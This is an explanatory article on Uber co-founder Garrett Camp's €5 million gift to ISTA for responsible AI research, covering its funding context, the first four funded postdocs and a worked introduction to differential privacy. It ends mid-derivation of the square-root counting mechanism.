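# Garrett Camp's €5 million gift to the Institute of Science and Technology Austria for AI research

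## The gift, the donor and the institute

In January 2026 Garrett Camp, the Canadian entrepreneur who co-founded the ride-hailing company Uber, gave €5 million to the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA) for research on artificial intelligence. ISTA is a publicly funded institute for basic research in Klosterneuburg, near Vienna. The gift's stated purpose is to advance AI as a trustworthy, human-centred technology that benefits society. In July 2026 ISTA launched the Responsible AI Program, which spends the money on early-career researchers.

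Camp signed the donation agreement on the ISTA campus on 13 January with ISTA's president, the molecular biologist Martin Hetzer, and its managing director, Georg Schneider. ISTA (2026) announced the gift on 24 January and described it as Camp's first to a European research institution.

Hetzer said the money would help ISTA understand more deeply how AI systems work and address their limitations, drawing on its strengths in computer science, mathematics and the natural sciences. Camp's reasons mostly concerned the kind of institution that does the research. He spoke of investing in an international community of researchers, and of innovation that grows "with integrity, transparency, and respect for human values". In ISTA's paraphrase, he also believes that the next breakthroughs in AI will come from places that put rigour, collaboration and long-term impact ahead of short-term speed. Neither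 of them named a problem the money should solve or a date by which to judge the gift, so anyone assessing it has to look at the research ISTA chose to fund.

Niklas Schmidt, a partner at the law firm Wolf Theiss, seems to have introduced Camp to ISTA. He said in ISTA's announcement that "we" had played a role in bringing "these two institutions together". According to his Wolf Theiss profile page, *Niklas Schmidt*, he heads the firm's tax team, practises as both a lawyer and a tax adviser, and handles the tax affairs of private clients and companies. ISTA did not say which side he was acting for. The phrase "two institutions" is slightly odd because ISTA named Camp himself as the donor, but Schmidt may have meant Camp.org, which ISTA describes as a not-for-profit research organisation that Camp created.

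The published accounts of the gift are all based on ISTA's own text. ISTA (2026) sent journalists a nearly identical copy of its website release through the science news service idw. On the same day, Lower Austria's state press office issued a German release, the Niederösterreichische Landeskorrespondenz's *ISTA in Klosterneuburg erhält Millionenspende von Uber-Mitbegründer Garett Camp* (2026), which combines ISTA's quotations with congratulations from two politicians. Johanna Mikl-Leitner, the state's governor, said the gift was further proof that ISTA's work is recognized worldwide. Her deputy, Stephan Pernkopf, said that AI must not be left to the United States and China alone, and mentioned €6 million that the state had already put into the field. Lower Austria helps to fund ISTA and appoints three of its 17 trustees, so its praise is not independent. In February the Austrian Business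 Agency ran a two-sentence notice in Invest in Austria's *Research Barometer*, citing ISTA's release as the source.

No independent report or criticism from the news agency APA, the broadcaster ORF or the newspaper Der Standard has been found, though one may exist. The public record so far consists of what the parties and their supporters chose to disclose. It leaves out the terms of the agreement, such as when Camp pays and whether the gift carries conditions.

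### The donor

Camp was 47 when he signed. He grew up in Calgary and studied at the university there, earning a bachelor's in electrical engineering in 2001 and later a master's in software engineering. For his master's, he worked on collaborative systems, evolutionary algorithms and information retrieval. In 2002 he co-founded StumbleUpon, a website that recommended web pages based on each user's tastes. eBay bought it in 2007 and sold it in 2009. Camp left in 2012, bought the company back in 2015 and replaced it in 2018 with Mix, which he had built in part through Expa, his firm for starting new companies.

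Uber, which began in 2009 as UberCab, made Camp a billionaire. In 2020 he moved "from a board director to a board observer" to concentrate on product strategy, according to his post quoted in TaxiPoint's *Uber co-founder Garrett Camp steps aside from his role*. A board observer attends meetings but has no vote.

His large-scale giving dates from November 2017, when he joined the Giving Pledge, a public commitment by very rich people to give at least half of their wealth to charity. In his pledge letter, *Garrett Camp*, Camp (2017) promised to give away half of his assets gradually. He wrote that a trip to Kenya had persuaded him to give time as well as money to projects where "hands-on systems design" could help people in need. He planned to begin by setting up a foundation, which became the Camp Foundation. Estimates from early 2024 put his fortune at about US$6.2 billion, so €5 million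 is roughly a thousandth of it. ISTA wrote that Camp has a history of supporting non-profit organisations that work on responsible and trustworthy AI, but it did not name any.

### The institute

ISTA was founded in 2006 and opened its campus in 2009 with 37 employees. Its first president was the computer scientist Thomas Henzinger, who still runs a research group there. Hetzer succeeded him in 2023. According to its annual report, the institute had 1,296 staff at the end of 2025, including 86 professors, 379 doctoral students and 263 postdocs (researchers with a doctorate who work in a professor's group on fixed-term contracts). ISTA plans to grow from roughly 90 research groups to 150 by 2036, with more than 2,000 staff. Construction of a seventh laboratory building, with room for about 30 of the groups, was due to start in 2026.

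In 2025 ISTA picked 79 doctoral students from more than 8,000 applications, about one in a hundred. Professorships are even harder to get. In a fact sheet from October 2025, ISTA reported 87 faculty appointments from more than 20,800 applications, or about one in 240. Four out of five of its professors have won grants from the European Research Council, the EU's main funder of basic research.

ISTA does only basic research, which aims to understand something whether or not it has a foreseeable use. Its fields are the natural sciences, mathematics and computer science. It keeps the rights to its discoveries and helps its researchers start companies. One of these, Neural Magic, grew out of work at ISTA and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and now belongs to the American software company Red Hat. But a donor should ordinarily expect theorems, algorithms, experiments and papers. Somebody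 else would have to use those results to make a finished product or change how companies deploy AI.

The gift also did not create a new field at ISTA. In January the institute listed the AI research that it already had:

- Christoph Lampert's group works on making AI safer, fairer, more robust and more respectful of private data.
- Dan Alistarh's group makes models cheaper to run.
- Francesco Locatello's group studies how AI systems can learn about causes and effects.
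- Alexander Bronstein, with Paul Schanda, steers a protein-prediction model towards agreement with laboratory data.
- Monika Henzinger works on training language models without giving away private information.
- Marco Mondelli's group develops methods for drawing conclusions from massive datasets.

ISTA also said that Thomas Henzinger, Krishnendu Chatterjee and Matthew Robinson would benefit. ISTA's *Camp Donation* (2026) lists the first four postdocs funded by the gift. They are in the groups of Monika Henzinger, Thomas Henzinger, Locatello and Bronstein, all of which were in the January announcement. Lampert's group, which ISTA had put first under the heading of trustworthy AI, has none so far.

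### What "trustworthy AI" means

ISTA called the AI it wants to see "trustworthy", "human-centred" and "responsible", and explained these words only through short lists of virtues. Much of this vocabulary goes back to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). A group of independent experts, appointed by the Commission in June 2018, published a draft that December, received more than 500 comments and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. The guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set seven requirements for it. A checklist for developers followed in July 2020.

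ISTA did not cite the guidelines, but its own terms fit the seven requirements closely enough for a comparison.

| Requirement of 2019 | What it covers | ISTA in January 2026 | ISTA in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People make informed decisions and keep control of the system | Not named | Not named, though one project supervises AI systems while they run |
| Technical robustness and safety | Accuracy, reliability, security, a fallback plan | Named | Named |
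| Privacy and data governance | Data protection, data quality, legitimate access | Privacy named | Privacy named |
| Transparency | Traceable systems, explained decisions, users who know that they face an AI | Only in Camp's remark about innovation | Named |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | No unfair bias, access for everyone | Fairness named | Fairness named |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Benefit to all people, future generations and the environment | Named, as benefit to society and "sustainable AI" | In general phrases; one project may save energy |
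| Accountability | Audits, clear responsibility, redress for harm | Not named | Named |

By July, ISTA had committed the programme by name to five of the seven requirements. The most surprising gap is human agency and oversight, because it is the requirement closest to "human-centred", the word ISTA put at the front of both announcements. The term has a fairly definite meaning among people who work on human-centred AI. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, defines it as an approach to design in which AI systems serve, augment and empower people rather than harm or replace them. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, in *Human-Centered AI*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, traces his version to public debates in 1997 with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab. Maes wanted software agents that take the initiative because they know what the user is interested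 in, while Shneiderman wanted software that its users understand and control. On that reading, an AI system can be accurate, private and fair but still not human-centred if it takes away people's control over decisions.

ISTA uses the word more loosely, in a sense closer to the European Commission's. In its 2019 announcement taking up the guidelines, excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission takes forward its work on ethical guidelines*, the Commission used "trustworthy AI" when listing requirements and "human-centric AI" when describing the international consensus it hoped to build. "Responsible AI" has much the same meaning in ISTA's texts, which name privacy, transparency, robustness and safety as its "core pillars". For practical purposes, all three terms here mean AI that is reliable, safe, fair, transparent and respectful of privacy.

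Some of these qualities suit a basic-research institute better than others. Researchers can define privacy exactly and prove that an algorithm provides it, or write down a safety rule and build a program that enforces it. Accountability, however, requires courts, regulators and complaints offices to provide redress for people wronged by an algorithm. ISTA lists accountability among the programme's aims, but not among the challenges that the first four projects address.

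### Training and using a model

An AI model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a sentence, an image or a patient's record, into an output, such as the next word, a label or a risk score. The output for a given input depends on the model's parameters, which are numbers that a computer sets during training. A toy model may have one parameter, while a large language model has billions.

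Training consists of a great many small corrections. Take a model with a single parameter *w*, which multiplies its input by *w*. Suppose that *w* starts at 2, that one example in the training data has the input 3, and that the right answer for it is 9. The model's output is 2 × 3 = 6, which is too low. The training program expresses the error as a loss, here the squared difference, (6 − 9)² = 9. It then computes the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss changes as *w* changes: 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18. The slope is negative, so a larger *w* would make the loss smaller. The program multiplies the slope by a small step size, say 0.01, and subtracts the result from *w*, which moves *w* from 2 to 2.18. For the same input the output is now 6.54, and the loss has dropped from 9 to about 6.05. With θ for all the parameters together, *L* for the loss, ∇*L* for its slopes and η for the step size,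 the rule is

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇*L*(θ_old).

Real training repeats this step many times, usually with the average slope for a batch of examples. For a language model, an example is a stretch of text and the right answer is the next word. Each correction depends on the examples used to compute it, which is why a finished model can reveal personal details from its training data.

Using the model, which specialists call inference, is simpler than training it. The computer evaluates the function on a new input. The parameters normally stay fixed after training, and researchers call a model frozen when they study it without changing them. A model that did well in training may still do badly in use, because new inputs can differ from the old ones. For example, a model trained on one hospital's records may do badly at another. Its owners can then retrain it, which is expensive for a large model,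 or run a separate program that checks each output as the model produces it. Many models also give a confidence score, which estimates how accurate a prediction is. The score comes from the same sort of calculation as the prediction, and it can be high when the prediction is wrong.

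## Where the money comes from and what it pays for

ISTA did not say whether Camp paid the €5 million himself or through the Camp Foundation, the private foundation behind Camp.org, and no other published source seems to answer the question. A gift of this size would be unusual for the foundation, according to its tax returns. US private foundations must report their assets and grants every year on Form 990-PF, which the IRS, the US tax authority, makes public.

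Grantable's *The Camp Foundation*, a profile that takes its figures from these forms, puts the foundation's assets at $39.8 million in 2024. Its grants from 2020 to 2024 total about $3.95 million. The €5 million ISTA gift was worth well over $5 million at January 2026 exchange rates, so if the foundation paid it, ISTA received more than all the foundation's grant recipients had in those five years combined.

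Other services that compile the same forms list most of the recipients. Granted AI covers 2020, GrantExec's *The Camp Foundation* covers 2022, and Intellispect's *Camp Foundation* covers 2023.

| Tax year | Assets | Grants | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.8 million | $775,000 | Global Change Data Lab ($500,000), Code.org ($200,000), Archive of Contemporary Music ($75,000) |
| 2021 | $41.3 million | $750,000 | Two grants of $500,000 and $250,000, recipients not identified |
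| 2022 | $33.8 million | $500,000 | Signal Technology Foundation ($250,000), Archive of Contemporary Music ($150,000), Allen Institute for AI ($100,000) |
| 2023 | $37.1 million | $1,425,610 | Every.org (two grants, $1,401,250 and $24,360) |
| 2024 | $39.8 million | $500,000 | Every.org |

Most of the foundation's capital arrived in 2021, when it reported revenue of $33.2 million. This increased the amount it had to give away, because a private foundation must distribute roughly 5% of its investment assets each year, though it has until the end of the following year to do so. For 2024 the Camp Foundation's minimum was about $2.2 million, and it had distributed $468,000. The rest was due by the end of 2025, a few weeks before the ISTA gift, so the gift could not count towards it. But the minimum for 2025 was probably about as high, and €5 million paid in 2026 would cover it more than twice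 over. The foundation therefore had a reason to make a large grant around the time of the gift. This is weak evidence that it paid ISTA, since grants to other charities would also have met the requirement.

The gift may have come from the foundation, which had already given money abroad. That would explain Niklas Schmidt's phrase "two institutions", but ISTA consistently called the gift Camp's. The foundation's tax return for 2026 may settle the question, because it would have to list any grant to ISTA. The IRS received each of the foundation's returns for 2020 to 2024 in November of the following year, so the 2026 return should arrive in November 2027.

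### Camp's record on responsible AI

ISTA credited Camp with supporting responsible-AI non-profits, and the foundation's filings contain one clear case. In 2022 the foundation gave $100,000, or 2.5% of the five-year total, to the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, for general support. Granted AI lists $200,000 in grants to the institute, but it seems to have counted the foundation's 2022 grants twice and left out those from 2021.

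The other identified grants have little to do with AI. The grant to Signal, which runs an encrypted messaging app, supported privacy in general. Code.org promotes computer science in schools, and Global Change Data Lab publishes the statistics website Our World in Data. According to Zeffy's *The Camp Foundation*, the foundation focuses on infrastructure, sustainability and conservation.

Sources outside the filings better support ISTA's statement. In early 2024 Oren Etzioni, a former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, started TrueMedia, a non-profit that built free tools for detecting political deepfakes (fake images, audio or video made with AI). According to GeekWire's *New AI nonprofit TrueMedia led by Oren Etzioni*, Camp backed it through Camp.org. The engineer Aerin Kim wrote in *From Deepfake Detection to AI Video Generation* that a donation from Camp alone made the group's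 first year possible. Georgetown University took over the project in December 2025.

TrueMedia does not appear among the foundation's itemised grants for 2023 or 2024. Camp may have funded it personally, or the money may have gone through Every.org, a donation platform. Every.org received $1.4 million in 2023 to pass on to charities chosen by either the foundation or the platform, and the filing does not list which charities received it. That money and the unidentified grants of 2021 make up more than half of the foundation's five-year total, and their final recipients are unknown. The filings therefore show only the minimum Camp has given to AI causes, and the true figure could be much higher.

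ISTA's statement is accurate, but the known history consists of two organisations, both linked to Etzioni, and goes back only to 2022. ISTA also claims that this was Camp's first gift to a European research institution, which depends on what counts as a research institution. In 2020, Camp's foundation gave $500,000 to Global Change Data Lab, a British charity that works with researchers at the University of Oxford. ISTA may not have counted it because it is more a publisher of research data than an institute with laboratories.

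### ISTA's public funding

Most of ISTA's money comes from taxpayers. The institute had an income of €171.5 million in 2025, according to a fact sheet by Austria's science ministry, the BMFWF (2026). Camp's gift equals 2.9% of that.

Camp's €5 million gift is small compared with the public money that ISTA can expect in the next decade. The federal government and Lower Austria share the cost of the institute under an agreement that they extended at the end of 2021. For 2027 to 2036, the agreement sets a maximum of €2,460 million for the federal government and €820 million for Lower Austria, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Textgegenüberstellung*, a side-by-side print of the old and new wording. Together, these amounts make up the €3.3 billion that ISTA quotes. They average up to €328 million a year, and the gift equals about 1.5% of that annual amount.

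Both sums are upper limits and cover buildings as well as research. Lower Austria's construction spending between 2022 and 2026 also counts towards its €820 million, so not all of the €3.3 billion is left for the ten years. Since ISTA intends to grow throughout the decade, it will probably draw less than the yearly average at the start. For the next few years, the gift is likely to be closer to 2.9% of a year's budget than to 1.5%. If ISTA spreads the money over three years, the gift will make up about 1% of the budget in each.

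ISTA receives the federal part under three-year contracts. The current one, the *Leistungsvereinbarung 2024* between ISTA and the ministry (formerly abbreviated BMBWF), runs from 2024 to the end of 2026 and allows for up to €575.8 million. Of this, €419.5 million is a block grant, which ISTA may spend as it likes within its legal mission. The remaining €156.3 million depends on results.

Over the longer funding period from 2017 to 2026, the conditional part comes to one third of the federal money. ISTA's *Annual Report 2025* describes this third as linked both to winning outside funds and to meeting performance targets. The contract separates the two. Half of the conditional money depends on outside income, such as research grants and donations. The other half depends on five targets of equal weight:

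- ISTA must have 3.5 doctoral students for every professor it had two years earlier.
- At least 70% of its doctoral students must graduate within five years of their qualifying exam's due date.
- At least 75% of its papers with more than one author must have a co-author from elsewhere.
- It must hold a set programme of public events and teacher training.
- It must carry out agreed measures on careers, diversity, international exchange and alumni.

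About one sixth of ISTA's federal funding depends on its outside income, half the share that a quick reading of the annual report would suggest. If ISTA misses a target, the ministry cuts the funding tied to that target in proportion to the shortfall. In the contract's example, having 76 professors at the end of 2023 means ISTA needs 266 doctoral students at the end of 2025, and with only 256 it would receive 96.2% of the funding tied to that target. ISTA actually had 379, so paying for more doctoral students out of Camp's gift would not earn it any more federal money under this target.

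ISTA's block grant averages €140 million a year, and nothing in the contract prevents the institute from using it to hire people to study responsible AI. Four more postdocs would add very little to its spending. Besides the sum itself, Camp's gift adds a commitment to one subject, at an institute that otherwise lets its professors choose what to work on.

### The other private donors

Private donations to ISTA have been growing. ISTA's *100 million in 5 years* (2022) reports that the institute had raised about €20 million in donations from 2007 to June 2022, when it opened a fundraising campaign. That figure cannot include the €25 million from Magdalena Walz, an Austrian entrepreneur who died in 2021 and left ISTA her fortune. Her gift is still the largest in the institute's history. Camp's €5 million is about a quarter of what ISTA had raised from donors other than Walz in those 15 years.

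The largest recent commitment comes from the NOMIS Foundation in Switzerland, which will give ISTA €4 million a year between 2026 and 2030 for unusually risky projects (ISTA, 2025). Daniel Tierney, the American investor who founded Wicklow Capital, gave €750,000 for fellowships that help researchers turn their results into products, and put €300,000 into start-ups (ISTA, *US Philanthropist Funds Translational Fellowship Program in Austria*, 2025).

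| Donor | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Magdalena Walz | About €25 million | A permanent professorship in the life sciences |
| NOMIS Foundation | €20 million | Risky projects, chosen by competition, 2026 to 2030 |
| Werner Siemens Foundation | €8 million | A laboratory for thermoelectric materials, over several years |
| Verbund AG | €5 million | A professorship in energy sciences |
| Garrett Camp | €5 million | Early-career researchers in responsible AI |
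| Wicklow Capital | €1.05 million | Fellowships and start-ups |

The closest comparison is with Verbund, an Austrian electricity company that also gave €5 million. Its gift established a professorship, currently held by the materials scientist Maria Ibáñez. Under the model ISTA advertised in 2022, a named professorship is permanent. When the holder retires, the title passes to another professor in the field, and returns on the donation continue to cover part of the cost. Camp's gift pays for people on fixed-term contracts. It can start more projects at once, and their focus can change with each round of applications, but it doesn't create a permanent post, as a gift for a professorship in responsible AI would have.

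### The promise to double donations

In 2022 ISTA told donors that the federal government would add a euro for each euro they gave. It wrote that this, combined with a "potential tax write-off", could result in a "leverage of 1:4".

Suppose that an Austrian who pays 50% tax on the top part of a very large income gives ISTA €5 million and can deduct all of it. The donor's tax bill falls by €2.5 million, so the gift costs the donor €2.5 million. The government then adds €5 million, and ISTA has €10 million, four times what the donor gave up. Taxpayers have covered the other €7.5 million, with €2.5 million in lost tax revenue and €5 million in matching funds.

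The tax saving in this calculation depends on the donor. Someone who pays no Austrian tax gains nothing from an Austrian deduction, and a foreign donor would need a comparable deduction at home to benefit. How the gift affected Camp's taxes is not public. Without any tax saving, a fully matched gift of €5 million has a leverage of 1:2.

ISTA's appeal left out the conditions on matching. Under the contract for 2024 to 2026, the federal government matches outside income the year after ISTA receives it, up to a ceiling shared by research grants and donations. That ceiling was about €165 million for the ten years to 2026, so the effect of another donation depends on how much ISTA has already raised. In a hypothetical year with a €20 million ceiling, a €5 million donation would bring in another €5 million of public money if ISTA had won €12 million in grants, but only €2 million if it had won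 €18 million. If grants had already reached €20 million, the donation would bring in no extra public money. ISTA is successful enough at winning grants that this could well happen, although the contract does not show how close it has come to the ceiling.

Donations from private individuals and foundations both qualify, so Camp's gift is the right kind of donation for matching whether he or a foundation paid it. Camp signed in January 2026, but a payment made that year would be due for matching in 2027, after the present contract has expired. The government could not use leftover funds from the old period, because ISTA loses whatever it has not drawn by 31 December 2026. Matching therefore depends on the next contract. The Austrian Federal Government's *RTI Pact 2027–2029* (2026), which sets research priorities for those years, leaves such matters to new agreements between the ministries and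 the institutes.

ISTA's recent publicity gives some reason to doubt that public money will match Camp's gift. Its 2022 announcement mentioned the doubling of donations in the opening lines, but neither of its announcements about Camp's gift mentions matching, nor does the account of private donors in its annual report for 2025. ISTA may simply have thought that public funding would not interest readers of a press release about a billionaire's gift. But it would probably have said so if it had been certain of turning the €5 million into €10 million, so €5 million is the only safe figure for now.

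### The Responsible AI Program

ISTA launched the program on 8 July 2026, almost six months after Camp signed. It was open to doctoral students, postdocs, scientific interns and residents whose projects promote fairness, transparency, privacy or accountability in AI. A Responsible AI Committee, with members from inside and outside the institute, judged the applications. ISTA did not name the members, and it described the response as "strong" without giving the number of applicants. The acceptance rate is therefore unknown, although ISTA publishes such figures for its doctoral program and professorships.

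All four winners are postdocs:

- Joel Daniel Andersson, in Monika Henzinger's group, works on methods that let AI learn from personal data without exposing it.
- Filip Cano, in Thomas Henzinger's group, works on correcting unsafe or unfair decisions while a system is running.
- Valentino Maiorca, in Francesco Locatello's group, works on finding the parts of a large model that a given input needs.
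- Marco Pegoraro, in Alexander Bronstein's group, works on the confidence scores of models that predict the shapes of proteins.

The four subjects are rather different, and the selection follows the existing strengths of ISTA's groups more than any single plan for making AI trustworthy. Open calls at basic-research institutes tend to produce this result. The committee chose among proposals that researchers had devised themselves, and each of the four subjects has a professor whose group already works on related topics.

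ISTA did not say whether the winners came to the institute because of the program or were already there, which affects what the gift achieved. If Andersson, for example, had no other funding, Camp's money paid for research that would not otherwise have happened at ISTA. If Monika Henzinger's group would have paid him anyway, the money in effect paid for whatever the group does with the salary it saved, which might also be research on privacy or might be an unrelated project in algorithms. Outsiders cannot tell which of these happened, and ISTA may not be sure either, since it would have to know what each group would have done without the award.

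How long the program will last is also unclear. ISTA wrote that its "three annual calls" would ensure "continuous opportunities" for early-career researchers. This could mean one call a year for three years, or three calls every year. The first reading seems likelier, because an annual call normally takes place once a year and the institute needed nearly six months to get from the donation agreement to the first winners. But "continuous opportunities" would overstate three deadlines spread over three years. The July announcement contains no date for the next call. If ISTA doesn't name a second cohort until 2027, that will more or less confirm that there is one call a year.

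### How much research €5 million buys

ISTA has not published the size or length of the four awards, but ordinary Austrian salaries allow an estimate. In 2025 Austrian universities advertised full-time postdoc positions at about €4,900 a month before tax. Employees in Austria usually receive 14 monthly salaries a year, and employers pay roughly another 30% in social insurance and payroll taxes. One postdoc therefore costs about

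€4,900 × 14 × 1.3 ≈ €89,000 a year.

At that price, €5 million pays for 56 postdoc-years. By the same calculation, a full-time doctoral student paid about €3,700 a month costs €67,000 a year, so the gift would cover 74 student-years, enough for about 15 five-year doctorates. ISTA sets its own salaries, so the real numbers will differ somewhat. They will be lower if part of the gift goes on travel, equipment or administration. If a fifth did, the rest would pay for 45 postdoc-years.

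Fifty-six postdoc-years is a modest addition for an institute with 263 postdocs, enough to employ all of them for about 11 weeks. It matters more within a single field. Spread over five years, it means 11 extra postdocs at a time, about the size of a large research group, all working on the reliability, privacy or fairness of AI.

"Three annual calls" could mean one call a year for three years or three calls every year. If every call selects four postdocs, as the first one did, and pays each of them for two years, three calls in all would cost about €2.1 million by the same estimate. ISTA could then use the rest, more than half of the gift, for larger cohorts, longer contracts or doctoral students. With three calls a year, the commitments would exceed €5 million at the eighth call, in the program's third year. The gift could fund either plan for a while, so the estimate can't settle which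 reading is right, but one call a year fits the budget more comfortably.

ISTA is most likely spending Camp's gift rather than putting it into an endowment, a fund that invests donated capital and spends only the returns. The institute's 2022 campaign did aim to build an endowment of €100 million within five years, and ISTA contrasted this approach with that of ordinary universities, where a donation "is given and spent". But €5 million invested at 4% would yield €200,000 a year, enough for two postdocs. The first cohort has four, at a cost of about €357,000 a year, and further calls are to follow. Returns would have to exceed 7% a year to support even the present group. If ISTA is spending the capital, the program will end when the money runs out.

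Endowing the gift would also have complicated the matching. The foundation that manages ISTA's endowment is not allowed to receive federal money. The government matches a donation to the foundation only once the foundation passes it on to ISTA, and does not match investment gains. Matching funds for an endowed gift can therefore take a long time to arrive, whereas ISTA can claim a match on money in its own account a year later, if the next contract still provides for it.

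### Other money for the same research

ISTA also provides the four postdocs with offices, supervising professors and computers, none of which Camp paid for. It has bought a share in MUSICA, an Austrian supercomputer. From 2026, that share gives its research groups 30 new nodes with Nvidia's B200 AI chips. Buying comparable equipment would have used up a large part of Camp's €5 million.

Some of the groups have other sponsors. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, supports Locatello's research on virtual cells, which are computer models of how living cells behave. Google signed a long-term agreement with ISTA in June 2025 that includes money for research projects, according to Vindobona's *ISTA and Google Forge Long-Term Research Partnership in Klosterneuburg* (2025). The agreement covers AI, advanced algorithms and brain imaging,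 according to ISTA's annual report. Several of the program's host groups do work close to the first two subjects, but neither source names the groups that receive Google's money.

The European Research Council is a bigger source of money than any of these companies. ISTA's researchers won nine of its grants in 2025, and 46% of their applications over the years have succeeded, excluding those for the small grants that help bring results to market. A standard grant is worth between €1.5 million and €2.5 million over five years, so two or three of them equal Camp's gift. Three days after announcing the gift, ISTA announced that it had also won one of the small grants. *ERC Grant to Bring Privacy to LLMs on Your Phone* (2026), published by ISTA, reports that Dan Alistarh received €150,000 to develop language models that can run on a personal device without sending private text elsewhere.

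Alistarh's project shows how the funding overlaps. Eugenia Iofinova, a doctoral student who works on it with him, is also the first holder of a Wicklow Capital fellowship for research on the same kind of private, personal AI. In January, ISTA named Alistarh among the researchers whose work Camp's donation would support, but no one from his group is in the first cohort. European and Wicklow money therefore funds the most immediately practical privacy project in ISTA's 2026 announcements, while Camp's donation funds Andersson's mathematical work on what an algorithm can reveal about the people in its data.

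## Mathematical proof: learning from personal data without exposing it

Language models can repeat passages of their training text word for word, including personal details. Joel Daniel Andersson, a postdoc in Monika Henzinger's group, designs training methods with a provable limit on how much a model can reveal about any one record. ISTA lists his project as "Streaming Differential Privacy: Efficient and Explicit Mechanisms". In this field, "efficient" mainly means that a method needs little memory. "Explicit" means that it follows a formula mathematicians can analyse, whereas many other methods rely on a numerical search.

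Andersson was already doing this work when ISTA picked him. He published from the institute in May 2026. *Improved Accuracy for Private Continual Cardinality Estimation in Fully Dynamic Streams* (2026), a January paper he co-wrote, credits the European Research Council with funding him. So Camp's money probably didn't bring him to ISTA or start this line of research.

### The privacy guarantee

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues proposed in 2006, is a property of an algorithm, not of the data. Take two datasets *D* and *D′* that are the same except for one record. A randomised algorithm *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs,

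Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

If ε and δ are small, the algorithm is about as likely to release any given result with Anna's record as without it. An outsider who sees the result can then learn very little about Anna that depends on her record.

The number ε limits how much an attacker can learn. Suppose δ is zero and an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that Anna's record was in the training data. After studying the model, the attacker can be at most 52.5% sure if ε is 0.1, 73% sure if ε is 1, and 88% sure if ε is 2. At ε = 8 the limit is 99.97%, which guarantees almost no protection.

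The number δ allows rare failures that can be much worse. *Tight Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Harrison and Leeman, 2026) gives the example of an algorithm that picks one of *n* people at random and publishes all of that person's data. This algorithm satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/*n*. Specialists therefore recommend a δ far below 1/*n*.

The usual way to meet the definition is to add random noise. How much noise an answer needs depends on its sensitivity Δ, the most that one record can change it. If a hospital counts its patients with diabetes, one patient changes the count by at most 1, so Δ = 1. For an answer that consists of many numbers, Δ is the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers. Gaussian noise, which follows the bell curve, is enough for ε below 1 if its standard deviation is

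σ = Δ √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

With ε = 0.5 and δ = one in a million, σ is about 10.6. The hospital's published count would typically be off by about ten patients, whether it has 400 diabetics or 40,000, so the same level of privacy causes a smaller relative error when there is more data.

### From training to running totals

Private training changes the correction step described in the first section in two ways. There, one example had a slope of −18, which moved the parameter *w* from 2 to 2.18. In private training, the program first clips the slope, shrinking any slope beyond a fixed limit to that limit. With a limit of 10, the slope becomes −10 and *w* moves only to 2.10. The program then adds Gaussian noise in proportion to the limit, because the limit is now the most that any single example can change the correction. In a model with many parameters, the limit applies to the length of the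 whole list of slopes. Specialists call this method differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD.

Now write *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on for the clipped slopes at successive steps. After *t* steps, the parameters are

θ_t = θ₀ − η(*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*_t).

The starting values θ₀ and the step size η reveal nothing about the data, so releasing the running totals of the slopes privately is enough to release the model privately at every step of training. In the simplest version of the problem, continual counting, each item in the stream is a single number that one person can change by at most 1. Large models need the same procedure for every parameter at once.

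If Anna's record changes the model at step 5, it also changes all the later slopes, because the program computes them from the changed model. *Beyond Square Roots* (Kalinin, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier proof by Sergey Denisov and colleagues that the sensitivity only needs to include the steps that use Anna's record directly. The later slopes depend on her record only through models that already contain the protective noise.

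### A stream of 1,024 numbers

Suppose training takes 1,024 steps and uses each record in only one of them. Let σ be the noise that would hide a change of 1 in a single published number. How large does the error in the running totals have to be?

The simplest method adds independent noise to every item. The variances add up, so the noise in the final total has a variance of 1,024σ² and a typical error of √1,024 σ = 32σ. Adding noise to the totals instead gives the final total the same typical error. The first item is part of all 1,024 totals, so changing it by 1 moves the list of totals by a distance of √1,024 = 32, and each total needs noise of 32σ.

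The binary-tree method, which two groups of computer scientists published independently around 2010, adds noise to the sums of blocks of length 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024. Any running total is the sum of a few blocks. For example, the total after 1,023 steps combines ten blocks, with lengths 512, 256, 128 and so on down to 1. An item can belong to 11 blocks, one of each length, so changing it by 1 moves the list of block sums by √11, and each block needs noise of √11 σ. The noise in ten blocks has a combined variance of 10 × 11σ² = 110σ², so the error in the total is √110 σ, or about 10.5σ.

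This is the worst case. One step later, a single block covers the whole stream and the error drops to √11 σ, about 3.3σ. Andersson and Pagh (2023) state in *A Smooth Binary Mechanism for Efficient Private Continual Observation* that the variance at step *t* is proportional to the number of 1s in the binary form of *t*. Such jumps are awkward in practice because the model's quality then depends on exactly when training stops.

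The square-root method is more accurate still. Let *A* be a square table of numbers with 1,024 rows, with 1s on and below the diagonal and 0s above it. Multiplying the stream by *A* produces all the running totals. There is another table *B* that gives *A* when multiplied by itself. Its top left corner is

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3/8 | 1/2 | 1 |

Each column continues downwards with the same sequence of weights, *f*₀ = 1 and *f*_k = *f*_{k−1} × (1 − 1/(2*k*)). The method multiplies the stream *x* by *B*, adds noise *z*, and multiplies by *B* again:

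*B*(*Bx* + *z*) = *Ax* + *Bz*.

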